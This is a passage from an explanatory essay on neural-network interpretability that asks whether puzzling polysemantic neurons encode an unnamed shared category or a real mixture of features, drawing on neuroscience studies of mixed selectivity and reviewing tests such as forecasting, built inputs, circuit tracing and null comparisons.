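All four accounts count against treating cats and cars as a single category, so the defender can't turn every mixture into one just by naming it. The accounts disagree about vertical rails because Quine's result depends on what one compares, and Murphy and Medin require more than a shared appearance. They would also disagree about things to save from a fire, but along different lines, because there is a good explanation for grouping these things even though they are hardly similar. A researcher who found a neuron for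 such things could call it coherent or mixed, depending on the account.

None of these standards works without some further choice. Convexity shows this most clearly, because it sounds purely mathematical. Let *x* be the list of activations in the previous layer, *w* the neuron's weights and *b* a constant. The activation of a ReLU neuron exceeds a positive level *t* whenever *w·x* + *b* > *t*. Suppose this is true of a cat, *x*₁, and of a car, *x*₂. Any point between them is λ*x*₁ + (1 − λ)*x*₂ for some λ between 0 and 1, and

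*w*·(λ*x*₁ + (1 − λ)*x*₂) + *b* = λ(*w·x*₁ + *b*) + (1 − λ)(*w·x*₂ + *b*) > *t*

The region where the neuron fires is always convex in the space of the previous layer's activations, so every such neuron passes Gärdenfors's convexity test, mixed or not. Many of the points between the real activations in that region may not correspond to any possible picture. The test is useful only in a space whose dimensions already mean something, and choosing those dimensions raises the same problem as choosing labels.

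### Neurons that mix variables in the brain

Neuroscientists have long had a version of this dispute. Many cells in the higher areas of the brain respond to several things at once, such as a sound and the movement an animal is about to make. Researchers call this *mixed selectivity*. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a response to more than one parameter "as defined by the experimenter". By this definition, whether a cell has mixed selectivity depends on the experimenter's choice of variables.

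A neuron that responds to both the size of a reward and its probability is mixed relative to those two variables, but could be unmixed relative to the value of an action, which combines them. The second description can be tested. A neuron that encoded average value should respond equally to one drop of juice for certain, two drops half of the time and four drops a quarter of the time, because each is worth one drop on average. A neuron that combined size and probability in an arbitrary way would be unlikely to do so.

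Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, looked for types of neuron in the posterior parietal cortex of rats, an area involved in decisions. Rats heard clicks, saw flashes, or got both for one second, then went to one of two ports to report whether the events had come quickly or slowly. Raposo's thesis, *The role of posterior parietal cortex in multisensory decision-making* (2015), describes the recordings from five rats in detail. A little over a third of the neurons clearly preferred one of the two choices, and about a third preferred either sound or light. Most mixed the two kinds of information, and a neuron's preference for a choice was almost unrelated to its preference for a sense (correlation 0.07).

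A mixed neuron could still belong to a type if many others had the same mixture. Raposo and colleagues therefore represented each neuron as an arrow whose direction showed how much the neuron contributed to signalling the choice and the sense. If neurons came in types, the arrows would bunch together. The researchers measured the angles between each arrow and its nearest neighbours. In all five rats, the neighbours were no closer than randomly chosen arrows would be.

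They then repeated the test, describing each neuron by the eight strongest patterns a statistical method found in the firing rates instead of by variables they had chosen. In one of the five rats, neurons had more close neighbours than expected by chance. The test also detected artificial clusters that the researchers planted in the data, so it could have found real ones of that kind.

Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the orbitofrontal cortex, an area that helps to weigh rewards. A Japanese press release, *適切な意思決定を可能にする神経回路* (2019), describes the task. Rats smelled a mixture of two odours and had to go left if one was stronger and right if the other was. Only correct choices earned water, and the side with the larger reward changed every 80 trials. A rat did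 best to choose by smell when it was confident and to choose the side with the larger reward when it was unsure.

In their 2017 preprint, *Categorical representations of decision-variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, Hirokawa and colleagues grouped neurons from rat orbitofrontal cortex by their responses, without using a model of the task, and found nine groups. They then fitted a simple model of how rats choose, and each group's responses matched one variable in it, such as reward size, decision confidence or integrated value. Neurons with connections to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain, carried only integrated value, which is some evidence that the brain sends that quantity on as a unit.

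The choice of variables explains part of this disagreement. A confidence neuron would look mixed if described only by the variables the experimenters controlled, since confidence depends on the blend of odours and on how well the rat is smelling them. If confidence is included as a variable, it is enough to describe the same neuron. But the choice of variables can't explain why one study found groups and the other didn't, because both looked for groups without relying on named variables.

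The areas and tasks also differed. Raposo and colleagues compared trials by sense and by choice, and didn't vary reward size as part of that comparison. If their neurons had fallen into types for reward size, the comparison could not have revealed them.

Any of the parietal neurons could also be redescribed as responding to a single variable. If a neuron's response is *a* × choice + *b* × sense, one can define that sum as a new variable and call the neuron pure. But if each neuron has its own *a* and *b*, a few hundred neurons need a few hundred new variables. Nine variables that describe nine large groups of neurons are much more useful. Similarly, a category for a single artificial neuron can be useful if it covers many kinds of image with one short description.

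Choosing the wrong variables can also make one continuous group of neurons look like separate types. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) showed this with invented data in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*. They placed one compact cluster of neurons near the pole of a sphere and a banana-shaped cluster along the equator. They then supposed that an analyst had wrongly picked a separate variable for each tip of the banana. An established test detected a gap between the neurons that fitted one of these variables better and those that fitted the other. It did so even though the banana was continuous, because some of the neurons in its middle were closer to the variable at the pole.

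To avoid this, Onken and colleagues grouped the neurons first, then searched ten candidate variables for the best match. They applied the method to 1,008 neurons from monkeys choosing between two juices. The neurons formed groups, which best matched the value of each offer, the juice chosen and the value of the chosen juice. An analyst still has to supply the candidates, so a group whose true variable isn't among the ten will be matched to the nearest wrong one.

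Even within the orbitofrontal cortex, the results conflict. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) found mixed, unspecialised neurons in monkeys weighing costs against benefits, though the population as a whole represented value and choice separately. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* found five groups of neurons in rats, but all five encoded most of the task variables. Neurons can therefore fall into types without each type encoding a single variable.

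*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) also questioned the parietal result. It used a later version of Raposo and colleagues' test and found that neurons in both the prefrontal and the posterior parietal cortex were not randomly distributed. By contrast, when Posani, Wang and colleagues compared areas across the cortex in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (2024), groups were rare within single areas and limited to the primary sensory ones, according to an abstract of the study from CNRS, the French national research organisation. The abstract also reports that neurons did form groups across the cortex as a whole, so whether neurons fall into types also depends on how widely one samples.

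Some conclusions don't depend on whether a mixture can be redescribed as a single category. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Livi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared layers of the mouse cortex, first assuming that each neuron encodes one variable and then allowing several. The paper describes the result as "agnostic" to this choice.

### Is "polysemanticity" the wrong word?

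A forum post, *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, makes the missing-category argument about language models in general. Its author looked through neurons in GPT-2 XL and rarely found unrelated meanings. Most neurons seemed to have one rather abstract theme, such as the closing remarks of a sales email or fears about 5G. The post suggests that neurons represent basic ideas, which the model combines to represent more specific ones. "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, might combine suspension bridges, San Francisco, orange things and steel structures. The post recommends calling such representations "compositional" instead of "polysemantic".

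The post's better example is the English word "gate". In a culture with separate concepts for pedestrian gates and vehicle gates, the word could seem to have two meanings, even though English speakers see one. The post also uses the Persian word *tarouf*, which names a form of courtesy that English speakers need several words to describe, and argues that a Persian speaker might regard each of those English words as polysemantic. This doesn't quite follow, because needing several words for one idea doesn't give any of the words several meanings.

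The palette could plausibly describe some neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues' example of the living female soccer player works the same way. But a combination of neurons can represent a specific idea whether or not each neuron has one meaning. None of the three "social security" neurons has an obvious single primary idea that covers all the phrases that excite it.

The post's evidence is also thin, since it consists of one person's impressions of an unspecified number of neurons, with no random sample or blind comparison. Chan reports that only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 (1.7%) had a short, automatically generated explanation that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activation. If most neurons had themes as easy to recognise as sales emails, a describer with an unlimited vocabulary should probably do better. The low figure doesn't prove that the rest are mixtures,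 since noise, a poor describer or a missing category would also lower it.

Chan thinks that when a neuron responds to the sum of two quantities, it is "a matter of perspective" whether the natural features are the quantities or their sum. Chan expects this to explain some seemingly polysemantic neurons, but not the clearest cases in language models, where the features are almost certainly unrelated.

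The post becomes unfalsifiable when it considers letting training define the primary concepts. If whatever a neuron responds to is a primary concept by definition, no neuron could be polysemantic, and we would learn nothing about how any neuron behaves by saying so.

A specific claim about the category would add testable predictions, as one of the post's own examples shows. A neuron in GPT-2 XL fires on erotic stories and on cooking instructions. The post suggests that their common theme is pleasure, but also notes that the two seem to connect on the word "cream". If the category is pleasure, the neuron should also fire on descriptions of massages and hot baths. It should instead fire on "shaving cream" and "cream-coloured walls", and ignore recipes that don't mention cream, if the category is the word. A neuron that mixed erotica with cooking might do none of these things.

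## Which tests can tell a missing category from a real mixture?

The explanations proposed for the neuron that fires on erotic stories and recipes are easy to test because they make different predictions about new cases. Researchers can use six methods to look for similar differences between explanations of other puzzling neurons.

| Test | If the neuron encodes one unnamed category | If it mixes unrelated features |
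|---|---|---|
| Forecast new activations | The category also predicts new kinds of trigger | New triggers resemble one of the old ones |
| Build special inputs | The common property alone excites the neuron | Each trigger works without any common property |
| Trace upstream causes | All triggers reach the neuron by the same route | Each trigger has its own route |
| Trace downstream use | Later layers use the signal as it is | Later layers separate the triggers again |
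| Compare separately trained networks | The same grouping recurs | The grouping varies |
| Compare with random groupings and untrained networks | One description fits better than chance | Only separate descriptions do |

All of these predictions have exceptions, and some of the exceptions are common.

### Forecasting new activations

A researcher can propose a category after seeing half of a neuron's examples, then use it to predict the neuron's activation on the other half. The second half should contain different kinds of examples, because if both halves contain cats and cars, the rule "cats or car fronts" will predict well whether or not the two have anything in common. Someone who had seen only the cradles and buses that excite the vertical-rails neuron might propose "vertical rails" and correctly predict that fire escapes would excite it too. The rule "cradles or buses" would miss them.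 The new images should also include near misses, such as buses with no rails in view, because a rule as loose as "things people make" would also predict that fire escapes excite the neuron.

A failed forecast counts against the proposed category, but a different category could still be right. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found a neuron in a Pythia language model that fired on JavaScript in a general collection of text. They then used its activation to pick out JavaScript from a separate collection of code in several languages. The selection scored 0.98 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Another neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored only 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for a random selection. The text it fires on suggests that it responds more broadly to web-programming syntax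 and to languages related to JavaScript. "JavaScript" is clearly the wrong label for this neuron, but the low score doesn't rule out "web programming".

### Forecasts without words

People may be able to recognise what activates a neuron without being able to name it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used a test that requires no labels. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it least. The participant then chooses which of two new photographs activates the neuron more. Guessing would be right half the time.

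The study covered 767 units from nine image networks, including InceptionV1, with about 84 randomly chosen units per network. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. When the example images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. They did worse when the examples were feature visualizations.

In the main experiment, the new photographs were the strongest and weakest activators in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two networks, using less extreme photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the photographs came from the 99th percentile of activation, and people given feature visualizations as examples did little better than chance.

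The drop could mean that weaker activations come from a second trigger. Zimmermann and colleagues doubt this because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, so they expect strong and fairly strong activations to reflect the same behaviour. But two triggers can easily produce a single peak. For example, two bell curves of the same size and width combine into one peak whenever their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart.

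A neuron can score high even if it has more than one meaning. If half of its strongest images showed cats and half showed cars, the chance that nine randomly chosen examples contained no cars would be only 1 in 512. Participants would nearly always see both and could recognise either. If only a tenth showed cars, 39% of such sets would contain none, and participants would do worse. A low score could also be due to noise or to a category that people can't see.

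Participants can score above chance without learning what excites the neuron. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each neuron's range. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a network with a different design. They still saw the weakly activating images, so they could rule out the photograph that resembled them. With the original examples, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but Colin and colleagues calculate that ResNet-50 was 23 points above its real baseline and ViT-B/32 was 27 points above.

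They therefore designed two tasks that people could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature appears. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people on six networks. The median clicking score ranged from 71 to 86 across the networks, compared with 50 for chance.

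If people clicked in the right place but gave conflicting descriptions, this would suggest a category they could recognise but not name. Colin and colleagues note that this combination is possible. However, they tested latents from sparse autoencoders, so their scores don't directly measure single neurons. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest scores for clicking accuracy and agreement between descriptions. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a theme such as "complex white structures" is real.

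A different version of the task would come closer to settling the question. Participants could see only the cats that excite a neuron, then choose whether a car front or a photograph that leaves the neuron silent is more likely to excite it too. If the cats and cars shared a property that people could pick up, even one they couldn't name, participants should choose the car more often than people who had seen uninformative examples. The test should be affordable, since Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running their own on all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000.

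### Building inputs that separate the explanations

Researchers can also isolate the proposed common property. For the vertical-rails neuron, they could draw plain bars on a blank background and paint over the rails in photographs of cradles and buses. If the neuron responds to rails, the bars should activate it and the altered photographs shouldn't. If it mixes cradles with buses, the altered photographs should still activate it.

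Researchers could also gradually change one trigger into the other, such as a cat into a car. A mixed neuron should respond less to the middle pictures, which resemble neither. But a neuron with one category might also respond less if the blending destroyed the property the two triggers share, so a weaker response is ambiguous. A strong response throughout would be more informative. It would suggest a single category, provided that the middle pictures no longer contained recognisable parts of either trigger.

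Artificial inputs can mislead because they differ from what the network saw in training. A real rail detector might ignore bars drawn without shading or texture. Wilam (2026) tries to avoid this problem in *Calibrated concept profiles*, which tests which neurons respond to features of Python. A program writes the test code, keeping only the feature of interest fixed and varying names, length and surroundings at the rates found in 253,398 real Python files.

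For a `for` loop, which repeats an instruction, one set of inputs contains real loops. A matched set has the word "for" elsewhere, such as in a comment or as part of a name. The neuron's score is

(average activation on loops − average activation on the bare word) / *σ*

where *σ* is how much the neuron's activation normally varies at similar places in ordinary code. Suppose a neuron averages 3.0 on loops and 2.8 on the bare word, and *σ* is 0.5. Its score is only 0.4, so it mostly follows the word, just as a neuron might follow "bank" in both senses. Like other built inputs, these can test only a category that somebody has already thought of.

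### How far to trust feature visualization

In feature visualization, a computer searches for an input that strongly activates the neuron, so nobody has to guess the category. But in *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue that the resulting images are unreliable evidence about how a network handles photographs. They showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations show arbitrary pictures while its responses to photographs hardly change.

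Their more relevant experiment used an unaltered InceptionV1. Each unit in its last layer stands for one class, such as a kind of animal, so we know what the unit should respond to. A good visualization of a class should activate much the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of that class do. In the first two thirds of the layers, though, the activations from visualizations and from photographs of the same class were only about as similar as the activations from photographs of different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

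Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, without strong assumptions about a function, the inputs where it is highest and lowest don't even reveal whether its value on a new input will be closer to the top or the bottom. For example, two neurons might both respond most to the same cat picture and least to the same blank wall, even though one reaches 90% of its maximum on cars and the other only 10%. Computing several varied images for a neuron helps, but these also come from near its maximum.

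Feature visualization supports one part of the verdict on neuron 4e:55 better than the other. The computed images contain cat faces and car fronts, and they do excite the neuron. Olah and colleagues also conclude that the neuron isn't responding to "some subtle shared feature", but feature visualization is much weaker evidence that the images lack such a feature. The neuron could respond less strongly to other things, or the computed images could excite it by a route that photographs rarely use. Geirhos and colleagues tested only last-layer units in their comparison with photographs, so they haven't shown that the verdict on 4e:55 is wrong. They recommend using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always combining it with other evidence.

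People also seem to learn less from feature visualizations than one might expect. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two square patches would change a unit's activation more when placed over part of a photograph. Feature visualizations gave them no substantial advantage over simpler aids. The 2023 study found photographs more helpful than feature visualizations in every network where it compared them.

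### Separate causes for one category

Another approach ignores what the examples look like and asks what makes the neuron fire on each. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start with the 100 images that activate a neuron most. For each image, they estimate how much every neuron in the layer below contributed. The contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *k* is

*Aᵢ* × ∂*Aₖ*/∂*Aᵢ*

which is the activation of *i* multiplied by how much *k* would change if *i* changed slightly. They then sort the images into groups with similar contributions and treat each group as a separate "virtual" neuron.

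Grouping images by contributions improves on grouping them by the activations of the whole layer, because contributions are more specific to the neuron. The layer's activations also reflect things that the neuron ignores, such as aeroplanes and boats in the case of one neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. If a single detector of bars fed the vertical-rails neuron, cradles and buses would have similar contributions despite being different objects.

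The method can't show that a neuron has only one meaning, because the researcher sets the number of groups in advance. Dreyer and colleagues mostly used two groups, but also tried three to five. They judged the results by how well CLIP, a network that compares pictures with phrases, separated the groups. They left tests with people to future work.

They split ResNet50's neuron 1929 into lipstick and boars. For another neuron, apparently 1506, they describe the groups as white spots on dark circular objects and white spots on bird wings. Neuron 1506 fires on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds, so "white spots on something dark" may be what these seemingly unrelated things share. The contributions to its activation could still differ, with curved edges helping to excite it in one case and feathers in the other.

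The dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 shows even more clearly that separate causes don't prove a mixture. Over three layers, Olah and colleagues found mirrored pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other at each step. Neurons that respond to either orientation then combine the two pathways. A head facing left might produce contributions of (1, 0) from the two pathways and a head facing right (0, 1). A neuron that combined a cat pathway with a car pathway would produce the same numbers for cats and cars. If set to find two groups, the method would split both neurons equally well, although most people would say the dog-head neuron has one meaning.

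The arrangement of the weights is more informative than the number of routes. The dog-head neurons respond to left-facing and right-facing heads at slightly different positions, so that the snouts end up in the same place. The two orientations therefore seem to be encoded as versions of one object. A similar alignment in a neuron that responds to cats and cars would be surprising.

Tracing all of a neuron's responses to the same upstream neurons doesn't prove that they form a single category either. Layer 4d of InceptionV1 carries its car signal in neurons that mainly detect dogs, so a neuron in layer 4e that relied on them would receive both signals through the same connections. Looking only one layer back, as Dreyer and colleagues do, would miss where the signals were combined.

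### What later layers do with the signal

If 4e:55 mixes cats with cars, a later neuron that uses it to detect only cars has to cancel out the response to cats. It might have a positive weight from 4e:55 and negative weights from neurons that respond only to cats, much as the invented terrier readout subtracted the other dog neurons. If later layers use a neuron's signal without separating it, as they do with the high-low frequency detectors, that is good evidence that it represents one category. Separating the signal is weaker evidence of a mixture, because a network might have a useful cutlery neuron and still have to distinguish forks from spoons.

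Researchers can also disable neurons and measure what the network does worse. Ait Hou and Hwa did this with GPT-2 for 53 words with two senses. They fixed groups of 142 neurons at their average values and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

| Neurons fixed at their average | Change on the first sense | Change on the second sense |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for the first sense | +0.55 | −0.10 |
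| Selective for the second sense | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Disabling the neurons selective for the second sense had a large effect on that sense and little on the other. The result for the first sense is less convincing, because disabling random neurons changed perplexity slightly more, though in the opposite direction. Disabling sense-blind neurons hardly affected either sense, so we can't tell from this experiment whether later layers use the word as a category. Later layers may use the category for something the experiment didn't measure, or other neurons may carry the same information.

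### The same grouping in other networks

Elhage and colleagues considered detecting polysemantic neurons by comparing networks. If each network combined features at random, a grouping found in only one network would probably be a mixture. But in their toy models, the groupings depended on which features occur together in the data.

Later work supports this. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to store which words appeared in pieces of internet text. The networks arranged features according to how they occurred together, so overlapping features could reinforce each other as well as interfere. Two networks trained on similar text might therefore develop similar overlaps. By contrast, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) assumes that different systems are likely to mix their features differently.

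The comparison should work better for mixtures that arise from a network's random starting weights. Shi and colleagues explain that noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can preserve these mixtures during training. A network with different starting weights should usually end up with different mixtures.

Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across networks. They ran the same inputs through two separately trained networks and paired neurons that were each other's closest match, judged by the correlation between their activations. They call these Rosetta neurons. Untrained networks had few, and larger untrained networks did not consistently have more. In trained networks, the number of Rosetta neurons rose with size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons. At a typical rate from their results, a network with ten times as many neurons would have about four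 times as many matches.

In one test, GPT-5.4, a language model that can read images, judged whether each neuron in a sample responded to a single feature, based on the 20 images that most activated it. In larger networks, it classified a larger share of Rosetta neurons, which recur across networks, as monosemantic, and a smaller share of the others. This suggests that recurrence is some evidence for a single meaning. But GPT-5.4 also has a limited set of categories, so it might label a neuron polysemantic because it has no category for the images' common theme. Failing to find a matching neuron in other networks is weak evidence of a mixture, since Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of all neurons in larger networks.

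Two neurons can also be highly correlated without encoding the same thing. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector. A grouping would be more convincing if it appeared in networks trained on different kinds of data, where different things occur together.

### Random groupings and untrained networks

People and programs can find themes in almost any set of examples, so a proposed theme needs to fit a neuron better than it would fit a random set. In August 2025, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, proposed a score that includes such comparisons. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron in ResNet-50, represent them with CLIP, and sort them into between two and five groups. They then measure three things:

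- how well separated the groups are
- how closely the groups match the dataset's class labels
- how clearly CLIP prefers one phrase for each group over the next best phrase on a list of 1,602

The index combines three measurements. Each is compared with results from randomised data and converted to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of these numbers, so a neuron at chance on all three scores 0.125. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the index's ability to tell real neurons from randomised data was 0.987 in a late group of layers and 0.940 in an earlier one.

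The comparison for separation has a serious problem. It randomises the data by rotating all the patches together in CLIP's space, which doesn't change the distances between them. The rotated patches should therefore form the same groups, and every neuron should score about 0.5 for separation. Gupta and Kumar instead report that separation alone perfectly distinguishes real neurons from randomised ones in the late layers, a result that the procedure they describe can't explain.

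Even a correct comparison with chance wouldn't distinguish a missing category from a mixture. The vertical-rails neuron's patches might fall into well-separated groups with clear names, such as "cradle" and "bus". The index would then classify the neuron as polysemantic with high confidence. It can't report a single group because the method always looks for at least two. The names also depend heavily on the model that supplies them. When Gupta and Kumar used a different CLIP text model, the new name-clarity scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.21.

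They also tested ten high-scoring neurons by replacing the patch of a picture that activated each neuron most. Activation rose when the new patch came from the same group as the original and fell when it came from the neuron's other group. They take this as evidence that the groups are real. But both groups come from the neuron's 50 strongest patches, so a neuron that responds to both should fire strongly on either. The fall suggests that the rest of the picture also affects the response.

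Another check is to compare a trained network with an untrained one, which still reacts to patterns in its inputs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared sparse autoencoders trained on normal Pythia models with others trained on versions with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the latents scored about as well for the random models, so a description that fits well can reflect the text rather than anything the model learned. However, latents from the random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, while those from later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range.

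Wilam builds both kinds of comparison into the Python test. One check shuffles the labels that mark which inputs are loops and which contain only the word. The real result must exceed 95% of the shuffled ones before anyone interprets it. The other compares the result with that of a model with the same design but random weights. A similar check for image neurons could show judges pictures from trained neurons, untrained neurons and random selections, without telling them which were which. If judges found themes such as "things on grass" equally often in all three, those themes would be very weak evidence of what the trained neurons respond to.

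### Three neurons and the tests they have had

The table compares the evidence for the curve detector 3b:379, the cat-and-car neuron and the vertical-rails neuron. "None reported" means the main studies of that neuron don't describe such a test.

| Test | 3b:379 | 4e:55 | Vertical rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on new examples | In part: Cammarata sorted over 800 patches without seeing their activations | AISafety.info says only cats and cars excite neurons like this one, but gives no details | None reported |
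| Specially built inputs | Drawn curves, lines and angles | Computed images, but no blends | A cradle pasted into a street, but no plain bars |
| Upstream causes | Earlier curve detectors | None reported for this neuron | None reported |
| Downstream use | Detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces | None reported | The pasted cradle changed the network's answer, but this doesn't show how later layers use the neuron |
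| Other networks | Curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet | None reported | None reported |
| Random groupings or untrained networks | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The case for 3b:379 is by far the strongest, though some of its support comes from tests of the whole family of curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues call their evidence from other networks anecdotal. The main gap is that Cammarata's two groups of curves didn't account for 45% of the neuron's activation.

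Tracing the inputs to neuron 4e:55 through several layers would help, but finding separate cat and car pathways wouldn't be enough to establish a real mixture. Researchers would also need to check whether later neurons cancel out the cats when they use the car signal. Photographs of snakes and ferrets would test the suggestion that the neuron responds to sleek things.

The vertical-rails neuron is the clearest example of a missing category, but it has been tested the least. Its label comes from two researchers looking at pictures. A first test would need only a few dozen photographs of park railings, prison bars and radiators, and of cradles and buses with their rails edited out.
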